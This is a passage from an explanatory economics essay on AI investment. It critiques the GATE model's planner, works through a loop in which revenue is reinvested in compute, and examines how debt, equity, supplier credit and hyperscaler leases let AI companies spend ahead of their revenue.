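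The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. With consumption growing at 10 per cent a year, the interest rate is 19.5 per cent and the same $50 trillion is worth only $7 trillion today. With faster growth, the prize would also be larger by then, but the Ramsey rule implies that the increase would not offset the heavier discounting. The calculation also assumes that a lead in chips turns into an equal lead in automation. If data or robots limit the pace of automation instead, the lead in chips could be worth very little.

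The wage bill measures what AI owners could earn, not what the world would gain. If an AI system takes over a job and its owner collects the former worker's pay, money has only moved from one person to another. GATE's planner values extra output, which happens to be of similar size. If digital workers doubled the amount of labour in the economy, output would rise by about 57 per cent with the same ordinary capital, or roughly $60 trillion a year. The $50 trillion wage bill is therefore a fair guide to the planner's gain, though an investor would be attracted by the wages themselves.

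Sevilla and colleagues reach a much more modest conclusion than GATE. They estimate that the computing cluster for the largest training run feasible by 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They write that their report does not cover whether companies or governments will spend even tens of billions on a single run, though they find it plausible. They also list evidence that might persuade investors, such as a new model earning more than $20 billion in its first year. Investors who respond to demonstrated success in this way are much closer to Davidson's than to GATE's planner, who needs no demonstration.

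### Prices, power and other omissions

GATE has no market prices, wages or interest rates. The planner moves a quarter of world output into AI directly, while real AI companies would have to persuade savers to fund them. Under the Ramsey rule, the interest rate would be about 35 per cent if consumption grew as fast as output does in 2027. Hardly anyone would build a house or a railway at that rate, so a market might neglect ordinary capital much as the planner does.

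The absence of prices matters more for testing the model. Prices such as interest rates respond to what people expect, so a version of GATE that predicted them could be tested years before any automation arrived. The GATE paper lists predicting prices among its priorities for future work.

Physical bottlenecks threaten the $25 trillion more directly. GATE's chip formula makes fast expansion more expensive, but a planner who pays enough can always get more chips. In reality, no amount of money can buy chips this year from a factory that hasn't been built. GATE also has no separate limit for electricity. Sevilla and colleagues studied such limits one by one and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production among the main constraints. If algorithms improved at GATE's initial rate from 2025 to 2030, that run would be worth about 7 ×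 10^30 effective FLOP. That is just past the point where larger runs begin to automate new tasks cheaply, and the run would come three years after the boom in GATE's default results.

The model also leaves out robots. *GATE* acknowledges that it lets software replace people in every task, including physical ones, even though much of that work would need equipment. Robots would have to come out of the budget for ordinary capital, so a planner who needed them could not let that budget run down.

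Other omissions make GATE's growth projections too low. The model holds non-AI productivity constant, so AI never speeds up medicine, materials science or any other research outside computing. The builders left this effect out partly because it can make growth accelerate without limit, which their solution method can't easily handle. Economists who work on AI and growth consider it one of the most important ways AI could raise growth. Including it would make the economy grow faster but wouldn't necessarily raise AI investment in the first year, because households that expect to be richer are less willing to save.

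A later model shows that the timing of investment could change too. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, and calculates the best share of output to invest in AI over time. If AI only raises productivity, the share starts high and falls because new ideas become harder to find. If AI only automates tasks, the share generally rises because the full benefits of automation take decades to appear. With both effects, the share first falls and later recovers.

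GATE is an automation-only model, yet its planner spends a quarter of world output at the start. Comparing the two models shows that foresight and automation together don't necessarily lead to heavy early spending, but it can't settle which model is right because they differ in many other ways. In GATE, heavy early spending depends on how quickly spending can push training past the threshold.

Potlogea and Ho reply that critics object from opposite directions. Sceptics say GATE omits robots, slow adoption and market power, while some AI researchers say it rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves rapidly without more chips or much economic growth. Potlogea and Ho also worry that if they keep adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable, they will have built in the answer they wanted.

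The second point is a fair warning. The first is weaker than it looks, because the two sets of omissions affect different results. Faster research outside computing would mainly raise growth later, when AI is already doing much of the work, while shortages of chips, power and robots apply from the first year. The two sets therefore can't cancel out in the figure for 2025, where nearly all the omitted factors would lower spending. The reply works better as a defence of Potlogea and Ho's broader claim that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth is impossible.

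### Underinvestment or a faulty model

Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why actual investment is so far below the planner's. Investors may expect governments to restrict AI or tax unusually high profits. They may dislike bets with unknown odds, assume the future will resemble the past, or copy other investors. Research also benefits rivals, although in GATE this hardly changes the first year's investment. Physical tasks may also cost far more to automate than the model assumes.

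Some of these reasons imply that the world is investing too little, while others imply that GATE is wrong. If investors are copying one another or assuming that nothing much will change, the world is underinvesting, and people who saw further could make everyone better off by spending more. If investors expect heavy taxes, each may be deciding sensibly while the world still invests too little. But if investors stay away because they know that chip factories are full and robots are expensive, they are right and the model is wrong. Potlogea and Ho, like Golub, mention possible harm to outsiders, which would reduce the best level of investment even if GATE were right about everything else.

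Misspecification is a stronger objection to the amount GATE's planner invests than to the decision to invest in advance. The $25 trillion figure depends on an exponent chosen by judgement, on research effort that expands fivefold overnight, and on a planner who can commandeer the world's chips. The case for investing something in advance requires only a large payoff, a delay between spending and earning, and a way for money to shorten that delay. A more realistic planner might build factories and power stations first and buy most of the chips later, when they are better and the premium is lower.

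GATE's default date is too early as a forecast whether the world is underinvesting in AI or the model understates the bottlenecks. In the first case, investors could bring the real date forward by deciding to spend more, but in the second, extra spending would mostly raise the price of chips.

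## How reinvested revenue drives AI spending

Under a revenue-reinvestment rule, the money for AI investment has to come from what customers pay for AI, whereas GATE's planner can invest a quarter of world output in AI before AI has earned anything.

Two equations describe the loop from compute to revenue and back:

**revenue = A × (effective compute)^b**

**spending on compute = k × revenue**

The term A converts compute into dollars. The exponent b is the revenue elasticity, the percentage rise in revenue that follows a 1 per cent rise in effective compute. At b = 0.5, a company needs four times the compute to double its revenue. The multiple k is the number of dollars the company spends on compute for each dollar it earns. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, earned $4.6 billion and spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure, which gives a k of about 1.6. These figures come from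 Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026), an article on the company's leaked accounts. A company with a k above 1 needs outside money, so in the strictest form of the rule k stays below 1.

### How fast the loop grows

Suppose a company earns $10 billion, b is 0.5, and chips and algorithms together become four times as efficient over a year. On a flat budget, the company would end the year with four times the effective compute and $20 billion of revenue. But the rule doubles the budget when revenue doubles. The larger budget doubles effective compute, which multiplies revenue by another 1.41 and raises the budget further. Each round multiplies revenue by the square root of the previous round's factor, and revenue settles at $40 billion.

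The general result takes three steps. Call the logarithmic growth of revenue r. Spending also grows at r, because k is constant. Effective compute then grows at r + g, where g is efficiency growth. Revenue grows b times as fast as effective compute, so r = b(r + g), which gives:

**revenue growth = b × g / (1 − b)**

A fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, a round number used for illustration, corresponds to a g of 1.386. GATE's starting rate is well below that, at 0.975, or 2.65-fold a year. The table shows yearly multiples at both rates.

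| b | Revenue and spending (efficiency ×4) | Effective compute (efficiency ×4) | Revenue and spending (efficiency ×2.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 2.65 |
| 0.7 | 25 | about 100 | 9.7 |

Revenue growth is very sensitive to b. If efficiency grows fourfold, increasing b from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the yearly revenue multiple from 4 to 8.

The multiple k doesn't appear in the formula, so a company that doubles its k gets more compute and more revenue, but afterwards both grow at the same rate as before. If efficiency grows fourfold a year, doubling k brings all later levels of compute forward by half a year, whatever the value of b, because half a year of technical progress would have doubled what the old budget could buy. A tenfold rise in k brings them forward by only about 20 months.

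Growth speeds up for as long as k keeps rising. If k doubled every year and b were 0.5, revenue would grow eightfold a year instead of fourfold. A company can keep raising k only while someone else is willing to cover a growing share of its costs.

### When b reaches 1

At b = 1 the rounds of reinvestment stop shrinking and their sum is infinite. That is partly an artefact of equations in which everything happens at once. A real company sets this year's budget after seeing last year's revenue, and its growth then follows a slightly different equation:

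**this year's growth = b × (last year's growth + g)**

The table starts after a year in which revenue doubled, with efficiency again growing fourfold a year. The entries are multiples of the previous year's revenue.

| b | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
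| 1.0 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | no limit |

When b is below 1, growth settles at the rate in the formula, though this takes many years when b is 0.7. When b is 1, the yearly growth multiple quadruples every year, and when b is above 1, it rises even faster.

No industry could do this for long, and even the fourfold case soon becomes impossible. Revenue of $100 billion growing fourfold a year would take about four and a half years to reach $50 trillion, which is what workers worldwide earn in a year. A constant b can therefore describe a few years at most. After that, either b falls because customers have no more money to spend on AI, or AI has made the whole economy much larger.

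### What the formula assumes

The formula is an illustration with several strong assumptions. It holds b, k and g constant, and it treats better chips, more chips and better algorithms as equally good for revenue. It also assumes that a company can buy any amount of compute without affecting the price.

The last of these is already doubtful. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and suggests that purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. When many companies reinvest at once, part of their spending goes into bidding up the price of the same chips. If the rent for a given amount of computing power rose by 30 per cent every year while algorithms kept improving at GATE's rate, g would be only 0.44. At b = 0.5, revenue would then multiply by 1.55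 each year, compared with 2.65 at GATE's starting rate.

AI's own contribution to research, by contrast, raises g. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, discussed an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. If that applied to GATE's rate for algorithms and left chips unchanged, g would be about 1.47, and revenue at b = 0.5 would grow 4.3-fold a year. This gain doesn't pass through sales, so a company's revenue could understate how fast its loop will soon run.

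### Last year's revenue, next year's revenue, or a cap

Companies don't all set budgets from the same revenue figure. With a budget based on last year's sales, long-run growth is the same as in the formula, but everything happens later. If revenue is growing fourfold, last year's revenue is only a quarter of this year's, so the lag has the same effect as cutting k by three-quarters. In general, a lag of L years delays every level of revenue by:

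**delay = L × b / (1 − b)**

A one-year lag causes a delay of about five months at b = 0.3, a year at b = 0.5, and two years and four months at b = 0.7. The delay grows with b because waiting for the money sets a company back further when it depends more on reinvestment.

Building time adds to the lag. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as the typical building time for a cluster the size of the one that trained xAI's Grok 3 model, although xAI built its own in 122 days. Meta's planned Hyperion site, which is several times larger, will take four to five years. If lags lengthen as projects get bigger, growth slows. If b = 0.5 and efficiency grows fourfold, a lag that lengthens by 0.2 years every year reduces revenue growth from fourfold to about 3.2-fold.

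A company that correctly forecasts its revenue one year ahead and spends accordingly gains as much time as it would lose from a one-year lag. Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, and the company projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops US$65 billion* (2026). With a k of 1.6, Anthropic could spend about $104 billion a year based on its run rate and about $312 billion based on the midpoint of its 2028 projection.

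This rule accounts for some future revenue, but it is still far from foresighted investment, because the company looks only a year or two ahead at its own sales and invests a fixed multiple of them.

Forecasts can also be badly wrong. If a company budgets for fourfold growth and revenue only doubles, it ends up spending twice its intended multiple of revenue. So far Anthropic has tended to forecast too low. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that its annualised revenue passed $4 billion in mid-2025, when its base-case projection for the year was $2 billion. A company that has beaten its forecasts will find it easier to raise k and will be less likely to notice when a forecast is too high.

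Long contracts make such mistakes expensive. Anthropic expects to spend $518 billion on infrastructure over the next decade, and Big Technology reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 80 per cent of this. The company therefore can't easily cut spending if revenue falls, whereas in the equations spending adjusts as readily to a fall in revenue as to a rise.

A cap is a looser version of the rule. The company follows its own spending plan until the ratio of spending to revenue reaches the limit its backers will accept. Suppose it triples spending every year, b is 0.3 and efficiency grows fourfold a year. Revenue then grows only about 2.1-fold a year, so the ratio rises by 42 per cent a year. If the ratio starts at 1 and backers stop at 3, the company hits the cap after about three years, and spending growth drops from threefold to 1.8-fold a year, which is the loop's own rate. A company that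 plans to grow spending more slowly than that never reaches the cap.

This version probably fits AI companies best. Under it, forecasters can learn almost nothing from spending data about where the cap is until the cap starts to limit spending.

### Arguments that the money will run out

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, makes an argument of this kind in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He starts with the cost of a complete system for training a leading model. The systems of 2024 cost $4 billion to $5 billion, and the one under construction in Abilene, Texas, for 2026 would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, so the cost is growing about 2.35-fold a year. At this pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then.

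When budgets stop growing, computing power in the largest systems can increase only through better chips, so it would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. By Nesov's figures, it grows 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes another 22 years.

Nesov's slow period assumes a flat budget, which the loop would produce only if more effective compute brought in no more revenue. At b = 0.3 and GATE's rate of efficiency growth, spending would still grow about 1.5-fold a year and raw computing power about 2.1-fold. The second 2,000-fold increase would then take ten years. However, the last training system in that series would cost about $9 trillion, so b would have to fall before then, and the increase would presumably take between 10 and 22 years. Nesov's conclusion assumes that AI has no transformative commercial success, but a fairly ordinary success would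 shorten the slow period a good deal.

One commenter on the post argued that Nvidia's profit margins would mostly disappear, making data centres 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. Nesov answered that this would save less than three years of the 22. The same commenter expected no obvious slowdown in AI progress until 2031 or 2032, even if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, because companies take time to learn how to use the compute they have.

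Epoch AI finds a similar limit for the whole industry. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the working stock at the end of that year. They can therefore grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share, but if they started at 20 per cent and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would reach about 80 per cent within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require total AI capital expenditure to more than double every year, starting from roughly $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already accelerating economic growth dramatically.

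*Finance and AI Timelines*, a reply to AI 2027 on LessWrong, expected the limit to arrive much sooner. It argued that investors valued AI companies as possible successors to Google or Facebook. OpenAI was valued at about $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, which has promised to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, at $32 billion. If the three had similar chances of transforming the world, the post argued, the differences had to reflect ordinary commercial prospects. It predicted that investors would force the companies to turn towards profit within 12 to 18 months. The companies would then move talent from research to products such as customer-service agents, and growth funded from their own cash would be "much slower".

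Events have gone against the forecast. The post assumed that building AI for research and coding would not be profitable, so companies would have to choose between making money and making progress, but coding turned out to do both. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and The Business Times credits its coding agent with much of its success among business customers. This does not affect the post's more general claim that growth is slower when a company can spend only what it earns, which follows directly from the equations.

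### Revenue as a measure of progress

Other forecasters use revenue to judge how close AI is to full automation, and say little about how it funds chip purchases. Ege Erdil, one of GATE's developers, does this with Nvidia's sales in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). He first estimates the revenue that would come with automating all work people can do remotely. American workers earn about $7.4 trillion a year in such jobs. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide, and he lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer of these jobs.

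If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. If it kept growing by the same dollar amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023, getting there would take centuries. Erdil assumes a path between these, with the growth rate falling by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubles. His median estimate for the time until remote work is fully automated is about 20 years. He cites internet companies as a precedent for slowing growth. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

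In the loop, slowing growth means that b or g is falling. If g stays at 1.386 and revenue growth starts at fourfold, a 30 per cent fall in the growth rate takes b from 0.5 to 0.41, and a second 30 per cent fall takes it to 0.33. Erdil expects the loop to speed up only once AI has automated much of the economy and the owners of that output can reinvest it.

He chose Nvidia, whose sales are other companies' spending on AI. Those sales therefore track AI revenue only while k is steady. If Nvidia's customers are spending ahead of their own revenue, its sales overstate how much useful work AI is doing.

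The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, added revenue to its forecasting model in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to estimate how much effective compute will produce an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points its score has risen on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. They extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieves an automated coder.

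In their model, index points rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and revenue rises exponentially with index points. Revenue is therefore a power function of effective compute, which is the first equation of the loop. The model lacks the second equation because it takes compute growth from series that the forecasters prepare in advance, so higher revenue does not increase spending on chips.

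The index currently rises by 15 points a year, so the past relationship implies tenfold yearly growth in revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead expect a slowdown and use five- to sevenfold as their median for the current rate. They give most weight instead to how much AI speeds up programmers, because it is clearer what speed-up would correspond to an automated coder. Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that revenue, programmer speed-up and the length of tasks AI can complete all gave him nearly the same date. The three concede that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, which would make such agreement less impressive. The simple extrapolations in their November update don't include revenue.

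### Evidence on the revenue elasticity

These works contain indirect evidence about b. Erdil estimates that AI earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip in early 2025, and that this figure had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, even though models had improved enormously. If the stock of chips and revenue both triple in a year while algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold. Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by the logarithm of effective compute growth (1.10/1.79) then gives a b of about 0.61.

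The same calculation works for the relationship between revenue and the capabilities index if 15 points on the index correspond to a tenfold rise in effective compute. The effective compute of the largest training runs grew tenfold a year in the decade before Davidson's slides.

| Observation or assumption | Yearly revenue multiple | Yearly effective-compute multiple | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
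| Constant revenue per chip (Erdil) | 3 | 6 | 0.61 |
| Past trend of the leading developer (AI Futures Project) | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Assumed current growth (AI Futures Project) | 5 to 7 | 10 | 0.70 to 0.85 |

The two higher estimates can't describe a loop with constant k. If b = 0.7 and efficiency grows fourfold a year, revenue would eventually grow 25-fold a year, and nobody reports or forecasts growth close to that for a whole year. Spending must have grown more slowly than revenue, or something besides compute must have raised revenue.

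b is likely to be higher for one successful company than for the whole industry, because a leading developer wins customers from its rivals, which raises its own revenue without raising the industry's. Estimates of b are also likely to be too high because businesses adopt AI gradually, and would have bought more for a while even if the models had stopped improving. The extra revenue pays for chips, so revenue and compute rise together. But slow adoption also lowers the estimates somewhat, because some of the revenue that today's compute will earn hasn't arrived yet. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead name two more influences on b, the share of compute used to serve customers and the profit margin on it.

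Anthropic's growth in early 2026 shows how loose the link can be. Its revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI, and its spending on compute reportedly doubled in the next, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Revenue rose first and spending soon after, as a reinvestment rule predicts. But revenue rose so suddenly that most of the increase must have come from better products and new customers, so a constant b fitted to that quarter would be useless for the next one.

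For the industry as a whole, 0.6 is therefore more credible than 1, and the true value may well be lower. In the fourfold case, values from 0.3 to 0.6 still give revenue growth of anywhere from 1.8-fold to eightfold a year, so the formula can't yet give a useful forecast by itself.

### Late revenue, falling prices and whole jobs

Revenue lags behind AI capability because customers take time to find uses for a newly released model. A company also earns nothing directly from AI that speeds up its own research. Revenue may therefore be a poor indicator of how close full automation is. This is a weaker objection to the spending rule, because a company can't reinvest money it hasn't received. If b is below 1, the lag delays growth without reducing its long-run rate.

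Competition is more damaging. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that competition can hold revenue down even as ability rises without limit, if enough developers are close to the frontier. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, relays an August 2026 *Financial Times* report of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic as Chinese rivals gained ground. Big Technology adds that businesses are sending more work to cheaper models that are good enough.

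The effect of price competition depends on whether prices fall once or keep falling. If competition cuts the revenue from any given amount of effective compute by 25 per cent once, revenue is delayed by about two and a half months in the fourfold case. If it does so every year and b is 0.5, revenue growth falls from fourfold to 2.25-fold a year. Lower prices also attract customers, so revenue will usually fall by less than prices do, and could even rise if demand responds strongly enough.

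Competition also affects how much automation a given level of revenue implies. If AI companies kept only a tenth of the value of their systems' work, full automation of remote work would correspond to $2 trillion of revenue instead of Erdil's $20 trillion. With revenue tripling each year, they would reach $2 trillion about two years before $20 trillion. Other readers of the AI Futures Project's post had the opposite worry, that trial projects and sales financed by suppliers could raise revenue without any improvement in AI's abilities.

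Current revenue may also come from a different kind of work than the $20 trillion, most of which is pay for whole jobs. An assistant that helps with parts of a job may earn little until it can do all of it. Revenue could then grow slowly for years and jump near the end, which no constant b can represent. Forecasters also have little evidence for choosing the revenue that marks a milestone. A remark in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggests watching for the point at which AI for coding seems about to earn more than all software engineers combined. That marker is sensible for coding, but it doesn't work for jobs in which AI earns almost nothing yet.

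The spending rule doesn't assume that revenue measures AI ability, so this objection doesn't refute it. But if most of the revenue comes only with the last steps to full automation, companies that fund themselves from sales will be short of money just before those steps, and someone else will have to pay for the steps.

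## How outside finance lets spending run ahead of revenue

AI companies already spend money that AI has not earned. It comes from their other businesses, or from lenders, shareholders and suppliers, and each year's spending has to fit a budget constraint:

**spending = operating cash flow + new debt + new equity + supplier credit**

Operating cash flow, the first term, is what customers pay a company minus its running costs. A company with savings can spend those too. The strictest reinvestment rule limits investment to the part of this cash flow that comes from AI. GATE's planner needs no outside money. The other three terms provide money today against expected revenue, but only as much as funders believe will come in and think they can recover.

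Outside money also has to grow with the business. Suppose that for each dollar of revenue, a developer has 60 cents left after paying for everything except compute, and spends $1.60 on compute. It then needs a dollar of outside money for every dollar it earns. If revenue starts at $10 billion and grows fourfold a year, it has to raise $10 billion in the first year, $40 billion in the second, $160 billion in the third and $640 billion in the fourth. The last figure exceeds the $500 billion or so of debt that all AI-related borrowers had issued in 2026 by the start of December, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. A fast-growing company can therefore outspend its revenue by a constant multiple for only a few years.

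### How much foresight each source allows

Managers can spend operating cash flow on a distant payoff without first convincing an outsider. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $82.0 billion from advertising and $30.7 billion from its cloud business in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion. Cloud revenue would not have covered this spending even if all of it had come from AI and cost nothing to earn, so advertising paid for much of it. AI may be weakening advertising as a source of money. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes part of the slowdown in Google's search revenue growth, from 19 per cent in the first quarter to 12 per cent in the third, to users who read AI summaries instead of clicking on links.

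Lenders are harder to convince. Suppose someone lends for one year, expects full repayment with probability p, and expects to recover a share R of the loan if the borrower defaults. If safe bonds pay r, the lender breaks even at an interest rate i that satisfies:

**p × (1 + i) + (1 − p) × R = 1 + r**

With r at 5 per cent, the lender has to charge:

| Chance of full repayment | If the lender recovers 90% after a default | If the lender recovers 30% |
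|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% | 8.8% | 23.8% |

A lender receives the same repayment whether the borrower's revenue doubles or grows tenfold, so a belief in transformative AI adds little to how much it will lend. Collateral, property the lender can seize, matters much more. Unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, yielded around 17.5 per cent in early December, but the company expected to pay 7 to 7.5 per cent on a loan backed by Nvidia chips.

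Chips are poor collateral for a long loan because they lose nearly half their value in two years at GATE's depreciation rate. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, compares loans against chips with loans against aircraft and warns that chips have shorter and less predictable economic lives.

Shareholders own whatever is left after lenders are paid, so they can fund a project with a small chance of a very large profit. For example, a project that costs $100 billion and has a one-in-five chance of yielding $600 billion after a year, and otherwise yields nothing, is worth about $114 billion at a discount rate of 5 per cent. A lender who financed all of it would have to charge 425 per cent interest, and would in effect be a shareholder. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), points out that share prices have run far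 ahead of debt pricing. This could be because shareholders are counting profits that lenders can never collect, or because shareholders are too optimistic.

Suppliers also have an incentive to provide money because they profit from the sale. Suppose a chip maker sells $10 billion of chips on credit, and the chips cost $3 billion to make. If nobody else wants the chips, the supplier profits as long as it recovers more than 30 per cent of the price. If other customers would pay cash for them, selling on credit means forgoing the full $10 billion in immediate payment. Suppliers should therefore offer credit most readily when demand is weak, so a rise in supplier credit could be a sign of weak demand.

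Several suppliers now finance their customers. Google, which sells computing power to Anthropic, agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $40 billion in the company, according to Verdict's *Alphabet plans $80bn equity raise as Berkshire invests $10bn* (2026). Of this, $30 billion depends on Anthropic reaching performance milestones. Broadcom has promised to back Anthropic's leases of its chips and equipment. Broadcom had the highest median borrowing cost relative to government bonds of the five chip makers in the Reuters report carried by CNA, so its lenders are apparently charging for some of Anthropic's risk. Critics call these arrangements circular. They pay for real chips, but the supplier loses its investment and its customer at the same time if AI revenue disappoints.

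### When revenue comes a year late

Developers have to order compute before they know what they will earn. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why a company that expected AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" within a few years wasn't buying far more compute. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. He said it might take one or two years, or possibly as many as five.

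He also gave a simplified account of a developer's finances. The developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for research. Customers pay it $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. The table applies those proportions to a hypothetical developer that expects revenue to triple each year and has to order compute two years ahead. The table ignores all costs other than compute.

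| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill for compute | 33 | 100 | 300 |
| Revenue if the forecast is right | 50 | 150 | 450 |
| Surplus | 17 | 50 | 150 |
| Revenue if growth comes a year late | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Surplus | 17 | −50 | −150 |

The late company needs $200 billion to get through years 2 and 3. If revenue then reaches $450 billion in year 4 and the company holds its compute bill at $300 billion, it makes $150 billion that year. Without a loan, however, it goes bankrupt before it can earn that profit. If the lead time had been one year instead of two, the company could have kept its year 3 order at $100 billion, and the shortfall would have been $50 billion.

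A company that wants to survive a one-year delay in revenue growth without outside help must keep next year's compute bill within this year's revenue. If it expects revenue to triple, it can order only a third of the compute its forecast would justify, and if it expects tenfold growth, only a tenth. A company this cautious therefore budgets from current revenue, as a company without foresight would. Outside finance lets it order more, but only if it has the money or a firm promise of it beforehand, because lenders are least willing to help once revenue is late.

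Amodei's own example uses bigger numbers. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had grown tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He could order compute to match that revenue, at $1 trillion a year for five years. But if the growth came a year late, Anthropic would have $100 billion to pay a $1 trillion bill, and if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would have $250 billion. To fill a gap of $750 billion to $900 billion, Anthropic would have had to sell new shares worth most of its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, just after missing its forecast.

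He overstates the risk when he says that even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt the company and that "there's no hedge on earth" against it. A company still growing tenfold a year would go from $800 billion to $1 trillion in about five weeks, and lenders would probably cover such a short gap. Revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt the company only if growth had also slowed sharply. His examples of being a year late and of fivefold growth are enough to support his argument.

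The Decoder (2026) gives his figures for Anthropic's revenue as $100 million for 2023, $1 billion for 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion for 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the run rate at the end of the year, and about twice the $4.6 billion that Anthropic earned during the year according to its leaked accounts. The run rate is the right starting point for his projection, but comparing it with a full year's compute bill makes the company look financially safer than it was.

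So far he would have ordered too little. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion implies a run rate of about $38 billion at the end of July 2026, but the actual rate was above $65 billion. Anthropic's later commitments still look cautious by the one-year test. Its planned $518 billion of infrastructure spending over a decade averages about $52 billion a year, less than it was already taking in, though spending may vary widely from year to year.

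Patel was not persuaded. He argued that because human wages total about $50 trillion a year, a company with a country of geniuses should be willing to buy $5 trillion of compute and use the AI itself if customers were slow to buy. This is close to how GATE's planner decides investment. The argument about value is sound, but a company, unlike the planner, can go bankrupt. It can be right about what its compute will be worth and still fail because it can't pay this year's bill. Amodei added that research compute has diminishing returns and that nobody could manufacture $10 trillion of it by 2027.

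### Borrowing on a stronger company's credit

OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that they could not support large infrastructure loans alone, so they rent capacity from hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, and in effect rely on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital will fund more than half of the $2.9 trillion cost of hyperscalers' extra computing needs from 2025 to 2028.

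His main example is Hyperion, Meta's data-centre project of about 2 gigawatts. Meta sold 80 per cent of it to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, so debt pays for about 90 per cent of the $30 billion project. The site should open in 2029. Meta will rent it under five successive four-year leases and can leave at the end of any of them, but if it leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed amount, Meta must make up the difference.

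Lenders have provided money more than three years before the first rent is due, through a bond that runs to 2049. They can lend this far ahead without much foresight about AI, because they mostly need to believe that Meta will still be able to pay, which it could do from advertising revenue. This leaves the judgement about AI to Meta. The arrangement costs Meta at least one percentage point more in interest than an ordinary bond, or over $5 billion in total. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this to keep the debt off its balance sheet and its share price high.

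Such deals make the budget constraint hard to observe. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have promised $970 billion in lease payments, of which $660 billion doesn't appear on their balance sheets. A forecaster who looks only at reported debt will underestimate how far these companies have spent ahead of their revenue.

### Bonds and shares in 2025 and 2026

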